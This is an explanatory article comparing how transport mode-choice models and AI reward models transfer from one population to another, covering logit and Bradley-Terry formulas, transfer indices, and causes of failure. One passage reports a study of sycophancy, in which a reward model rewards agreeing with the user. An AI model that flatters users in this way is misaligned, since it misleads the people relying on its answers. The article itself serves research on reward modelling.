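# Do preference models learned from one rater population transfer to another?

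## What does it mean for a preference model to transfer?

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of several options people will choose. Its builders fit it to recorded choices, then use it to predict unrecorded ones. Transport planners have used such models since the 1970s to forecast how many commuters will drive, take the bus or walk. AI companies use a kind called a reward model, which scores each output of an AI system by how much people are likely to prefer it.

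Suppose a company pays contractors in the United States to read pairs of chat assistant responses and pick the better one. It trains a reward model on their picks, then trains the assistant to write responses that score highly. Most of the assistant's users live in India, and none of those users took part in the comparisons. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, points out that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors encodes some implicit way of combining those contractors' preferences, which differs from the preferences of society. The scores may still suit the Indian users, but nobody can tell from the American data alone.

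The contractors are the source population here, whose choices were used to train the model. The users are the target population, whose choices it now has to predict. Transport researchers, who started on this problem fifty years before preference-model researchers did, call these the estimation context and the application context.

### The same formula in both fields

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and describes paired comparisons such as games between two players. Every item *i* has a strength *p* greater than zero, and the probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j* is

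$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Practitioners usually write the strength as the exponential of a score *r* that can take any value, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The formula then becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training searches for the weights that make the raters' recorded picks most probable. In each round, a pair changes the weights in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave to the rater's actual pick, so a pair the model already predicts correctly with 95% confidence has very little influence, and a pair it predicts wrongly has much more.

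A transport planner starts from the other end, with measured features of each option. The score of option *i* is a weighted sum, and the multinomial logit model turns the scores of all the options into probabilities:

$$V_i = c_i + b_{time} \cdot time_i + b_{cost} \cdot cost_i + \dots \qquad P(i) = \frac{e^{\mu V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mu V_j}}$$

With only two options and μ set to 1, the logit formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula, with *V* in place of *r*. Rawat therefore describes the reward model as a binary logit model and traces it to the economist Daniel McFadden's 1974 work on choice. The connection to choice models is deliberate. When Christiano and colleagues introduced the modern method of training on human comparisons in 2017, they took their formula as a special case of the Luce-Shepard choice rule, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*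 (2024). That rule, from mathematical psychology, makes an option's chance of being chosen proportional to its value.

The letters in the logit formula need names, because different kinds of transfer failure attach to different letters.

The *b*s are taste coefficients, which measure how much a minute of travel or a euro of cost counts for or against an option. The *c*s are constants that capture whatever the measured features leave out. *A Review of the Evidence for the Temporal Transferability of Mode-Destination Models* (Fox and Hess, 2010) lists reliability, comfort, climate, and hilliness for people walking or cycling among the features left out of models of travel mode. μ is the scale, which determines how strongly a difference in scores affects the choice. As μ approaches zero, people choose as if at random. The specification is the planner's decision about which features enter the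 score and in what form, such as whether cost enters in euros or as a share of income.

Choice data cannot reveal the scale μ separately from the coefficients. Doubling every coefficient and halving μ gives identical predictions, so modellers set μ to 1, as Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit* shows. The scale still affects the estimated coefficients. If residents of two cities have the same tastes but those in one city make noisier choices, the two sets of estimates will differ by a common factor, and a careless reader would conclude that residents of the noisier city care less about everything.

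The data also don't determine the level of the scores. *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a chapter of a manual on travel-mode choice, gives driving alone, sharing a ride and taking transit scores of −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0, which yield choice probabilities of 69%, 25% and 6%. Adding one to all three scores doesn't change these probabilities, so planners set one option's constant to zero and interpret the other constants relative to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that reward models have the same property, since only the difference between two rewards matters. A score of 4.2 from a reward model trained on American raters is therefore not comparable to a 4.2 from one trained on Indian raters.

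### A small example

Suppose commuters in a city choose between car and bus. The car takes 30 minutes and costs €6, while the bus takes 45 minutes and costs €2. A planner has fitted a model with a time coefficient of −0.05 per minute, a cost coefficient of −0.4 per euro and a constant of 0.5 for the car. The car scores 0.5 − 1.5 − 2.4 = −3.4, and the bus scores −2.25 − 0.8 = −3.05. The car scores 0.35 lower, so the model predicts that 41% of commuters will drive. Dividing the time coefficient by the cost coefficient also gives a price for time of 0.05/0.4 = €0.125 a minute, or €7.50 an hour.

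In simple transfer, the planner applies the model unchanged to a second city, here one with the same roads, buses and fares. The prediction is again 41%, falling to 24% if the cost of driving rises by €2. The table shows what would actually happen if the second city differed from the first in exactly one respect.

| Population | Car's lead, times scale | Share driving | Share driving if the car costs €2 more |
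|---|---|---|---|
| Source city | −0.35 | 41% | 24% |
| Target with a car constant of 1.0 | 0.15 | 54% | 34% |
| Target with a cost coefficient of −0.2 | 0.45 | 61% | 51% |
| Target with a scale of 0.5 | −0.175 | 46% | 36% |

If only the constant differs, the borrowed model gets the level wrong by about 13 points but the response to the price rise roughly right. If the cost coefficient differs, both are wrong: time is now worth €15 an hour, and the price rise moves 10% of commuters where the model predicted 17%. In the city with the lower scale, the model's predicted level of 41% is close to the true 46%, but it still overstates the effect of the price rise by about as much as when the cost coefficient differs. A planner who checked the model only against today's traffic would accept it and then misjudge the toll it was borrowed to evaluate.

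The arithmetic is the same when the options are two chatbot responses instead of a car and a bus, and the attributes are length and factual errors instead of time and cost. The constants have no obvious counterpart, since "response A" is not the same option from one choice to the next, as the bus is. A general liking for, say, polite openings has to be part of the score.

### A dozen coefficients against billions of weights

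Models in the two fields are alike only in that they compute a score. *BisonBiogeme*, the documentation of a program for fitting choice models, gives a typical small example, in which Swiss travellers choose between the train, the car and Swissmetro, a proposed underground line. The model has a time coefficient, a cost coefficient and three constants, one of them fixed at zero, so there are four numbers to estimate, each with a name and an expected sign. Models used in practice are bigger, but a dozen or so coefficients is common.

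To make a reward model, engineers take a language model already trained on a large body of text, remove the part that predicts the next word, and attach a layer that converts the network's final internal state into a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives a size range of 350 million to about 70 billion parameters. The last step is a weighted sum of features, as in the logit model, but the features are a thousand or more unlabelled numbers that the network computes from the text. Training normally changes the layers that compute these features as well as the weights in the sum.

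A planner whose model fails in a new city can compare the two cities' time coefficients and judge whether the difference is plausible. Nobody can do that with an individual weight in a reward model. The planner can also keep the taste coefficients and re-estimate only the constants and the scale from a few hundred local interviews. This is one form of updating, which means correcting a source model with a small sample from the target population. It is not obvious what part of a reward model would correspond to the constants.

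A reward model's size is also an advantage. The model's score depends on the prompt as well as the response, so it can in principle rank the same two answers differently for a question in Hindi and a question in English. A travel model can make such a distinction only if someone included a variable for it. Whether a reward model makes the distinction correctly depends on the comparisons it was trained on, and as Rawat cautions, comparisons determine differences in reward only over the range of material that raters compared.

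### Transfer, transferability and four levels

Transport researchers cite the definitions given by Koppelman and Wilmot in 1982, which Fox, Daly and colleagues quote in full in *Temporal transferability of models of mode-destination choice* (2014). Transfer means using "a model, information, or theory about behavior developed in one context" to describe the same kind of behaviour in another. Transferability is "the usefulness of the transferred model, information or theory in the new context". In their earlier review, Fox and Hess were surprised that no other paper they read defined the term.

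A model's usefulness in a second population is a matter of degree. Every model is a simplification, so none will fit a second population perfectly, and a researcher with enough data can always show that the two populations' coefficients differ. In *Spatial Transferability of Travel Forecasting Models*, Sikder, Pinjari and colleagues think it more constructive to ask whether a model transfers well enough by some practical standard. The usual benchmark is a local model, fitted to the target population's own choices. The transfer index measures how much of the local model's gain in fit the transferred model achieves.

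Sikder and colleagues also describe four levels at which a model might transfer, a hierarchy they credit to Ben-Akiva (1981) and Hansen (1981). The top level is the theory of behaviour, which holds that people choose the option with the highest utility. The second is the mathematical form, such as logit, or probit, which assumes normally distributed errors. The third is the specification, and the fourth is the parameter values. Transfer is less likely at each lower level, and a failure at one level damages every level below it. For example, if the specification leaves out income and richer people mind costs less, a cost coefficient from a poor city will be wrong in a rich one, even if people on equal incomes behave identically in both.

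Applied to the assistant, the theory is that a rater's choice between two responses reflects how much better one seems than the other, plus some noise. The Bradley-Terry model gives this theory its mathematical form. In a reward model, the specification is harder to separate from the parameter values because the network learns its own features during training and stores them in the same weights as everything else. It is therefore unclear what it would mean to say of a reward model, as a planner can of theirs, that the variables transferred but the parameter values did not.

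Nearly all the tests in transport assume that the theory and the form carry over. Fox and colleagues explicitly assume that the type of model carries over and that only the specification of the utility function affects how well the model transfers. The following sections also deal mostly with specification and parameter values.

Studies have found that planners almost always have to adjust some of a model's coefficients before it is fit for use in a new area, although researchers were once confident that even these values would transfer. Richards and Ben-Akiva argued in 1975 that a truly behavioural model should predict for other populations and places with its coefficients unchanged, according to *An Early Stopping Bayesian Data Assimilation Approach for Mixed-Logit Estimation* (Xie, Hillel and Jin, 2021). This was plausible because older models described traffic between zones specific to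 one city, whereas the new models described individuals, who have to trade time against money everywhere.

### Why planners borrow anyway

Planners borrow models from other places because surveys are expensive. The 1986 travel survey of the Toronto and Hamilton area, which Fox and colleagues use, collected interviews from 61,453 households, 4.2% of those in the region. Few smaller places can pay for a comparable survey, and many also lack staff who know how to estimate a model, according to Rossi and Bhat's *Guide for Travel Model Transfer* (2014), a manual for the US Federal Highway Administration. American planners have had national guidebooks of ready-made parameters since the late 1970s. One of these, the National Academies' *Travel Demand Forecasting* (2012), reviewed the evidence and found that transfer worked in some studies and not in others. It supplied parameters anyway because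 many areas have too little data to do anything else.

The practice continues with newer kinds of transport. *Assessing the spatial transferability of mode choice models* (Kavta, Bösehans and colleagues, 2024) examined whether Amsterdam and Manchester could share a model of how travellers use hubs of shared electric vehicles, because building a separate model for each city takes so much time and money.

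Rossi and Bhat warn against the common practice of copying a few coefficients from someone else's model into one's own. The estimate for travel time depends on what else was in the model, so planners should transfer the whole model. They also point out that to show rigorously that a borrowed model works, an agency would have to survey its own residents, fit a local model and compare the two. An agency that could afford this would have no reason to borrow. So researchers run the tests, mostly on cities that did not need a borrowed model, and the agencies that do need one have to rely on the results without knowing whether they apply.

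Even a city that conducts its own survey must transfer its model over time to make forecasts. Planners fit a model to this year's choices and use it to predict travel twenty or thirty years ahead. This assumes that today's sensitivities to time and cost will still hold, which Rossi and Bhat call an axiom of travel modelling. Fox and colleagues point out that the future population cannot be sampled. Researchers can therefore test this kind of transfer only on past data, by fitting a model to an old survey and checking it against a newer one from the same place.

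Fox and Hess give a hypothetical forecast in which the share of trips made by car grows from 40% in 2000 to 70% in 2030. Uncertainty about inputs such as population and fuel prices gives the 2030 figure a margin of 10 percentage points either way. If changes in the coefficients could add another 10 points, they widen the margin to 20. That is the worst case, since independent errors would partly cancel and give a margin of about 14, but planners commonly run scenarios for the inputs and none for the coefficients. A reward model also relies on preferences staying the same, though over a shorter period. Engineers freeze it before they train the assistant against it, and therefore before the people who will judge the assistant's answers have asked their questions.

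## How is transfer measured?

Nearly every measure of transfer needs a sample of choices made by the target population. A researcher fits a local model to these choices and compares how well it and the borrowed model predict them. The comparison usually uses the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to the options people picked. A perfect model scores zero, and worse models score lower. On 1,000 choices between two options, a model that always predicts 50% scores −693.

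Suppose a planner has interviewed 1,000 commuters who choose between car and bus in a target city. The reference model in the table does not use travel times or costs. It gives every commuter the same probabilities of choosing car and bus, equal to the shares of the sample that chose each.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | −650 | 52% |
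| Transferred | −600 | 55% |
| Local | −570 | 57% |

### Testing for equality

The transferability test statistic, or TTS, asks whether the source coefficients could be the true coefficients of the target population:

$$TTS = -2\,[LL_t(\beta_s) - LL_t(\beta_t)]$$

*LL*ₜ is the log-likelihood on the target's choices, βₛ is the source coefficients, and βₜ is the local coefficients. Here the statistic is −2 × (−600 + 570) = 60.

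Even if the source coefficients were exactly right, the local model would fit slightly better because its coefficients also fit noise in the sample. If the source coefficients are right, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the model has coefficients. With eight coefficients, its average is 8 and it exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time, so a value of 60 is decisive evidence that the source and local coefficients differ.

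Suppose the planner interviews only 100 commuters, and each model fits as well per choice as before. The log-likelihoods are −65, −60 and −57, the statistic is 6, and the model passes, even though the two cities are no more alike than before. The statistic grows by 0.06 with each interview, so the model passes with 258 commuters and fails with 259. With 60,000 commuters the statistic would be 3,600. Fox and colleagues therefore expect the test to reject transfer whenever there are enough data. Rossi and Bhat suggest softening the test by rejecting only at the 2% level, but in this example the model would still fail with more than about 300 commuters.

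### The transfer index

Koppelman and Wilmot devised the transfer index in 1982 to measure how much of the local model's advantage a borrowed model retains:

$$TI = \frac{LL_t(\beta_s) - LL_t(ref)}{LL_t(\beta_t) - LL_t(ref)} = \frac{-600 + 650}{-570 + 650} = 0.625$$

The borrowed model achieves 62.5% of the local model's gain over the reference, an index of 0.625, whether the planner interviewed 100 people or 1,000. An index of 1 means the borrowed model predicts as well as the local model, and a negative index means it predicts worse than the reference.

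The result depends heavily on the reference. If the planner used a coin flip (−693) instead of the overall shares, the same two models would give an index of 0.76. Fox and Hess therefore allow comparisons between studies only where the reference has the same specification. The overall shares are also hard to beat, because they come from the target population and the borrowed model was estimated without them. A wrong constant alone can push the index below zero. Rossi and Bhat report that when Sikder and Pinjari (2013) transferred models of daily activities between California and Florida, the index was negative in both directions, but rose to nearly 0.8 after they re-estimated the constants.

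Small samples distort the index too. A model with eight coefficients gains about 4 points of log-likelihood on average by fitting noise, and in the sample of 100 commuters the local model scored only 3 points higher than the transferred one. Researchers can correct for this by fitting the local model on one part of the target sample and comparing the models on the rest. Nowrouzian and Srinivasan (2012) set aside 15% of each region's survey for this comparison in a study of three Florida regions. A transferred model can predict held-out choices better than the local one, which gives an index above 1.

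A related measure, the transfer rho-squared, leaves out the local model:

$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{LL_t(\beta_s)}{LL_t(ref)} = 1 - \frac{600}{650} = 0.077$$

The borrowed model's rho-squared of 0.077 measures how much better it fits than the reference model, but whether that is a good result depends on how predictable the choices are. The local model's rho-squared is only 0.123, and the ratio of the two is the transfer index, 0.625. Rossi and Bhat find that researchers report rho-squared less often because it gives little intuitive sense of the fit.

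### Pass or fail, or a matter of degree?

Early studies relied mainly on equality tests. Steven Lerman objected to this in *Interspatial, intraspatial, and temporal transferability of travel-choice models* (Burnett, Lerman and Mäcke, 1981). According to Fox and Hess, he argued that the field had defined transferability too restrictively and that researchers should explore its extent instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. In the same book, Moshe Ben-Akiva argued that researchers need pragmatic criteria as well as statistical tests because no model is perfectly specified.

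The example of the 100 and the 1,000 commuters supports them, because the conclusion depended on the sample size, while the planner wants to know how bad the forecasts will be.

Koppelman and Wilmot's results show that a model can fail a test of equal coefficients and still forecast well. They divided commuters to central Washington, D.C., into three groups by area and transferred models between them. The tests rejected equality for every pair of areas, yet the transferred models provided close to 80% of the information that local models did. Koppelman and Wilmot also pointed out that, although equality is symmetric, a model from area A may work well in area B when the reverse transfer fails.

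An equality test is still useful for detecting whether two models differ by more than chance, but a low statistic from a small sample is weak evidence that they are alike. The transfer index measures the size of the shortfall but has no threshold for deciding whether 0.625 is good enough, so researchers have to set one themselves. Nowrouzian and Srinivasan counted a transfer as successful if its log-likelihood was within 10% of the local model's, and 20 of their 24 transfers succeeded. By that rule, the model with a log-likelihood of −600 passes easily, but so would one at −627, which achieves only 29% of the local model's gain. Sikder and colleagues list an acceptable error threshold among the things the field still has to settle.

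### Single coefficients and total shares

A planner who wants to know where a model fails can compare it coefficient by coefficient. The relative error measure for a coefficient is

$$REM = \frac{\beta_t - \beta_s}{\beta_s}$$

If the cost coefficient is −0.4 in the source city and −0.2 in the target city, the relative error is −0.5, so residents of the target city appear half as sensitive to cost. A scale half as large in the target city would produce the same error, but it would also halve every other coefficient.

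Sampling error can also make coefficients look different. To check for it, a researcher can pool the two populations' choices and fit a model with an extra "difference" coefficient for each variable that applies only to the target population. An ordinary significance test then shows which differences are larger than chance would explain. Rossi and Bhat consider this more rigorous than comparing overall fit, but both surveys must have measured every variable the same way. If one city's survey counted waiting time as travel time and the other's did not, the time coefficients will differ even if commuters in both cities have the same preferences.

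Aggregate measures ignore individuals and compare predicted with actual totals. For each option *m*, with predicted share Ŝ and actual share *S*, the relative error is

$$REM_m = \frac{\hat{S}_m - S_m}{S_m}$$

This shares a name with the coefficient measure but is a different quantity. Researchers often combine the errors for all options into a root mean square error, in which the predicted shares serve as weights:

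$$RMSE = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_m \hat{S}_m \, REM_m^2}{\sum_m \hat{S}_m}}$$

Rossi and Bhat describe a value of 0.3 or less as generally acceptable. This is lenient, since the borrowed model in the earlier example would pass with an error of about 0.25, even though it predicted that 41% of commuters would drive and 54% did. Dividing the borrowed model's error by the local model's error gives the relative aggregate transfer error, or RATE. The planner also needs held-back choices to calculate RATE, because a logit model with a full set of constants reproduces the shares in its own sample exactly, and the planner would be dividing by zero.

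A model can predict totals correctly despite large errors about individuals, as long as the errors cancel. Mamun and Sabbir (2012) transferred models between Dallas–Fort Worth and the San Francisco Bay Area without any variable for travel cost, and still predicted the shares of car and transit well. Rossi and Bhat object that most people in the sample drove anyway, and that a model without travel costs is useless for judging a toll or a fare. Poor predictions of totals don't necessarily mean that transfer failed, either. Fox and Hess note that if fuel prices jump unexpectedly, a forecast may be wrong even though the model transfers perfectly.

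### Predicting the effect of a change

Agencies borrow models mainly to judge tolls, fares and new lines, so a more relevant test is whether the model predicts how choices respond to such changes. In a policy-response test, the researcher changes one variable, such as the price of driving, and divides the transferred model's predicted change in shares by the local model's. A ratio near 1 indicates good transfer.

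In the earlier two-city example, where the price of driving rose by €2, the ratio is about 0.9 when the cities differ only in the car constant. When they differ in the cost coefficient or the scale, the ratio is about 1.8, so the borrowed model predicts nearly twice the actual effect of the price rise.

Studies have found that measures of fit and measures of response can give conflicting results. Karasmaa (2007), in *Evaluation of transfer methods for spatial travel demand models*, transferred models from Helsinki to Turku and tested a 10% rise in the cost of driving alone and a 30% rise in public transport times. Models with similar test statistics could predict very different responses. In Sikder and Pinjari's study, re-estimating the constants raised the transfer index in every case. But when they added ten years to everyone's age in the data, the adjusted models predicted the resulting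 changes no better than the unadjusted ones, and sometimes worse.

Only a handful of studies run such tests, according to Sikder and colleagues, and the others rely on the assumption that a model with the right shares also has the right sensitivities. The tests use the local model's prediction in place of the true effect, so if both models omit the same important variable, they can agree and both be wrong. Real changes give better evidence, but researchers seldom get to study one. One example is from the 1970s, when the University of Massachusetts combined free buses with much higher parking charges.

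### Measuring transfer in reward models

Researchers judge reward models mainly by pairwise accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines as agreement with the true ranking of pairs of outputs. In practice, it is the share of pairs in which the model gives the rater's chosen response the higher score.

*PEBS* (2026) reports accuracy on PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries compared chatbot responses. A reward model trained on 1,113 participants correctly ranked 64% of the pairs from 278 other participants. An accuracy figure like this is hard to interpret without knowing what random guessing and the best possible model would score.

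The lowest baseline is a coin flip, which scores 50% on randomly ordered pairs. These pairs have no equivalent of a baseline that predicts a constant or the overall share of each answer. A stricter baseline would be a crude rule, such as always preferring the longer response.

The upper limit on accuracy is below 100% because raters are inconsistent. If raters pick the better response 80% of the time on every pair, no model can predict their choices with more than 80% accuracy. Researchers can estimate this limit by showing raters the same pairs twice, but the rate at which raters repeat their choices can be lower than the limit. In this example, they would repeat their choices 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If some pairs are easy and others are toss-ups, a 68% repeat rate is consistent with any limit between 68% and 80%.

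Comparing a transferred model with a local one, trained on the target population, corrects for much of the effect of rater noise, because the noise limits both models. The 278 PRISM participants came from the same pool as the 1,113, so 64% is roughly what a local model of this kind achieves on them. A model trained elsewhere that scored 61% would look mediocre on its own, but it would have kept 11 of the local model's 14 percentage points above chance.

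The transfer index carries over directly, since the Bradley-Terry probabilities give a log-likelihood. Suppose an American reward model scores −640 on 1,000 held-back pairs from Indian users, a model trained on other Indian pairs scores −610, and a coin flip scores −693. The index is

$$TI = \frac{-640 + 693}{-610 + 693} = 0.64$$

A simpler version uses accuracies instead of log-likelihoods. If the two models rank 62% and 66% of the pairs correctly, the ratio is (62 − 50)/(66 − 50) = 0.75.

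The two versions can give very different results, because accuracy ignores confidence. Suppose the source model gives the better response a two-point lead in every pair, and therefore an 88% chance of winning. The target raters have the same tastes, but their score differences are half as large, so they pick the better response only 73% of the time. The source model and a model of the target raters favor the same response in every pair, so the accuracy index is 1. The log-likelihood index is only 0.26, because the source model's probabilities are far too high. Choosing the best of several responses depends only on their order, so the accuracy version is adequate. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences, so the log-likelihood version is more informative for that purpose.

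Both versions of the index become unstable when the local model barely beats chance. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) compares a global reward model with models adapted to seven countries. The global model ranked 51.64% of Mexican raters' pairs correctly, and the best adapted model ranked 53.28% correctly. If the adapted model is treated as the local model, the index is exactly 0.50. But the percentages are consistent with a test set of 366 pairs. If that is its size, the two models differ by six pairs and the 0.50 is close to meaningless.

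Accuracy on existing comparisons also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will work well in training, just as a travel model that fits current trips may not predict how people respond to a new policy. Training moves the assistant toward responses unlike those that raters compared, and the reward model has to rank these too. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained language models against reward models in a synthetic setting. They found only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained against it, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different assistants.

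How well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness depends on how the model is used and on which prompts and responses it is tested. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a public benchmark of the same name and found that accuracy on it strongly predicts how well a reward model picks the best of several responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results of reinforcement learning much worse than accuracy on the training prompts did, and even correlated negatively with those results. A transfer index for the Indian users should therefore be based on their own prompts and on responses that the assistant actually writes.

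The full equivalent of a policy-response test would train one assistant against the American reward model and another against the Indian one, then have Indian users compare them. A simpler version changes one thing about a response, for instance by doubling its length or inserting a factual error, and checks whether its predicted chance of winning falls by the same amount under both reward models.

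## Why does a model that fits one population fail on another?

A transfer index of 0.6 shows a planner how much the borrowed model has lost, but not why. The remedy depends on the cause, and a remedy for one cause can worsen the effects of another. Rossi and Bhat list three causes: people in the two regions may respond differently, the model specification may leave something out, or local circumstances may differ in ways that no variable captures. A transfer can also fail because one population chooses more noisily or faces options that the other never had.

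### Tastes differ

In the two-city example, the second city had a cost coefficient of −0.2 instead of −0.4. If its residents earn the same as those of the first city but are less bothered by spending money, the planner could not have predicted the difference from the first city's data. Rossi and Bhat write that assuming equal behavioural reactions in two regions "has no basis in research", and that only data from both can show whether the reactions are equal.

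A coefficient is an average over many people, so it can differ between two cities even when the same types of people live in both. If some commuters have a cost coefficient of −0.5 and the rest have one of −0.1, the average is −0.4 in a city where three quarters of commuters are the first type. It is −0.2 in a city where one quarter are.

Sun, Xu and Wei simulated the same problem for reward models in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026). They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to infer a simulated rater's tastes from some of that rater's comparisons. The raters used in training had preference weights from two clusters. The model correctly predicted 92.5% of the choices of new raters from those clusters, but only 69.4% for raters from a third cluster.

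### The specification leaves something out

Suppose that people's sensitivity to cost is 10 divided by their income in thousands of euros. A planner who ignores income will estimate a sensitivity of 0.25 per euro in a region where incomes are close to €40,000, and 0.125 in a region where they are close to €80,000. The two models look incompatible, even though everyone in both regions follows the same rule. A planner who enters cost divided by income into the model will find the same coefficient, 10, in both regions.

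Galbraith and Hensher (1982) compared models of commuters from two suburban areas of Sydney. According to the National Academies review, the model that used cost divided by income transferred better between the areas than the one that used cost alone, though statistical tests still rejected the hypothesis that the coefficients were the same in both areas.

An omitted variable also distorts the coefficients of the variables that remain. If *x* is in the model and *z* is not, the estimated coefficient of *x* is approximately

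$$\hat{b}_x \approx b_x + d \cdot b_z$$

where *d* is the amount by which *z* tends to rise when *x* rises by one. (The formula is exact for linear regression and a good guide for logit.) Suppose the true cost coefficient is −0.4 and each point of comfort adds 0.3 to the score, but the model has no variable for comfort. If services that cost a euro more are half a point more comfortable, the estimated cost coefficient is −0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.25. In a city where all services are equally comfortable, it is −0.4.

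If *d* is the same in both cities, the bias is the same too, so the model will transfer well despite being wrong. In both cities, it will underestimate the effect of a fare rise that brings no extra comfort.

Reward models readily learn such associations. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) studied sycophancy, or agreeing with the user. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on data in which agreement correlated with correctness, then weakened that correlation to varying degrees in the test data. In the worst case, the model's accuracy was 47%, no better than a random model's 49%. In a parallel test with another kind of bias, accuracy fell to 31%, so far below chance that the model must have relied on a cue that now favored the wrong answer. A method designed to remove the sycophancy cue from the features stayed within 0.05 of a model trained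 on unbiased data.

Omitting a variable distorts a model's coefficients even when the variable is unrelated to everything in the model. *Specification Analysis for Quantal Choice Models* shows that the omission also changes the random part of the score. If the missing variable contributes as much variance as the random term already had, the noise variance doubles and all the measured coefficients shrink by about 30%. Adding superfluous variables, however, leaves the correct coefficients unbiased in large samples.

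Koppelman and Wilmot (1986), in *The effect of omission of variables on choice model transferability*, measured how much adding variables to a travel choice model improves its transfer. They transferred models between three areas of Washington, D.C., first with only the travel modes' service characteristics and constants, then with cars per driver added, and finally with government employment and the number of workers in the household added as well. Transfer improved roughly in proportion to how much the same variables improved fit in the target area. They thought models with only service characteristics and constants were unlikely to transfer well enough for practical use.

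### Constants absorb local circumstances

Rossi and Bhat give the example of a region whose central city taxes wages. Its commuting patterns may differ from those of a region without the tax, even if residents of both would react to such a tax in the same way. If a model fitted to the first region has no variable for the tax, its constants will include the tax's effect. A planner who copies those constants to the other region forecasts as if its residents paid the tax too.

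Planners often adjust the constants until the model reproduces current traffic. This works if only the constants were wrong. But suppose the target city's true cost coefficient is −0.2, so that 61% of its commuters drive, while the borrowed model predicts 41%. Raising the car constant by 0.8 makes the model match the 61%. If driving then becomes €2 more expensive, the share who drive falls by 10 percentage points. The adjusted model predicts a fall of 20 points, which is further off than the 17 predicted by the unadjusted model.

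Reward models have no constants for individual options, but the conditions under which raters work can affect them in a similar way. Suppose a company tells its raters to reject any answer that offers a medical diagnosis. The reward model learns to penalize diagnoses because of the company's rule, whatever the raters think, and applies that penalty even when users want a diagnosis.

The raters' condition can have the same effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) analyses how judgments shift with a rater's state. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training an assistant against a reward model.) If tiredness, for example, comes and goes independently across raters, and the judgments it shifts still centre on a stable preference, it acts like extra random noise. But if most raters work at the end of a long shift, the reward model learns the preferences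 of tired people, and collecting more comparisons under the same conditions doesn't help.

### Choices are noisier

In the earlier example of raters with the same tastes but half the scale, a two-point lead won 73% of the time instead of 88%. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly would then lose 15 points of accuracy on the second group, even though the two groups have the same values. The second group may be reading in a foreign language, or hurrying because the company pays by the item. Lower accuracy on a new group is therefore weak evidence that its raters want something different, unless a local model does clearly better on the same choices.

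Travellers' scales differ too, for instance when bus times are harder to find in one city than in another. The scale can also change within one city over time, as it did in Toronto. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* warns marketers that price coefficients may differ between two markets because shoppers in one are more indecisive, rather than because their price sensitivity differs.

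A logit model cannot distinguish these explanations, because its predictions depend only on the products of the scale and the coefficients. Suppose the estimated coefficients are −0.05 for time and −0.4 for cost in the source city, and −0.025 and −0.2 in the target city. The target's residents may have the same tastes and a scale of 0.5 instead of 1, or they may have a scale of 1 and care half as much about both time and money. Both accounts always give every option the same probability, so more choices of the same kind would not help. If the target's coefficients were −0.05 and −0.2, however, no single multiplier would convert one city's coefficients into the other's, so their relative tastes would have to differ.

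Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016) describe in *Discrete choice models* how to check whether a common multiplier is enough to explain the differences between groups' coefficients. The analyst fits a separate model to each group, then a joint model with common coefficients, then a joint model that also lets scale differ between groups. If only the last fits about as well as the separate models, the groups appear to share relative tastes and differ in scale.

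This test can mislead badly. Davis and colleagues simulated 5,000 pairs of samples in which one group weighed the options and the other chose at random. If the scale was allowed to differ between the groups, an analyst could conclude that both had the same preferences. When the scale is near zero, any set of preferences predicts random choices, so the first group's coefficients also fit the second group. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting each group's rescaled coefficients, which would show that the second group's are indistinguishable from zero.

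The same obstacle arises within a single population. Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that models said to separate random variation in scale from random variation in tastes do not do so, and that they fit better because they allow more flexible distributions.

Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* stresses that the scale exists and matters when someone applies the model, even though the data do not reveal it. If hurried Indian contractors have a scale of 0.5 and Indian users reading at leisure have a scale of 1, a reward model fitted to the contractors will understate how strongly the users prefer the better answer.

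### Extra data that can separate scale from taste

Hess and Rose accept that a second measurement, used alongside the choices, could separate the two. Response times are one candidate. Sun and colleagues use a drift-diffusion model, in which a rater accumulates noisy evidence at a rate equal to the score difference and answers when the evidence reaches a threshold. Suppose careful raters pick the better response 88% of the time, while a hasty group and a lukewarm group each pick it 73% of the time. The hasty group has the same tastes as the careful raters but a threshold half as high, while the lukewarm group has the same threshold but feels only half the difference between the responses. Under this model, the hasty group answers in about 30% of the careful raters' time, and the lukewarm group takes about 20% longer than the careful raters.

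In Sun and colleagues' simulation, adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on the third cluster of raters from 69.4% to 87.5%. On real food choices by 42 people, with sixteen example choices from each new group, they raised it from 63.1% to 70.5%. Sun and colleagues also prove that a simplified transformer given only choices will mispredict some new raters, however many examples it is given. This limit applies to a model that adapts from examples without retraining; a local model fitted to the new raters' choices can avoid it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably. For long chatbot answers, response times would also be mostly reading time.

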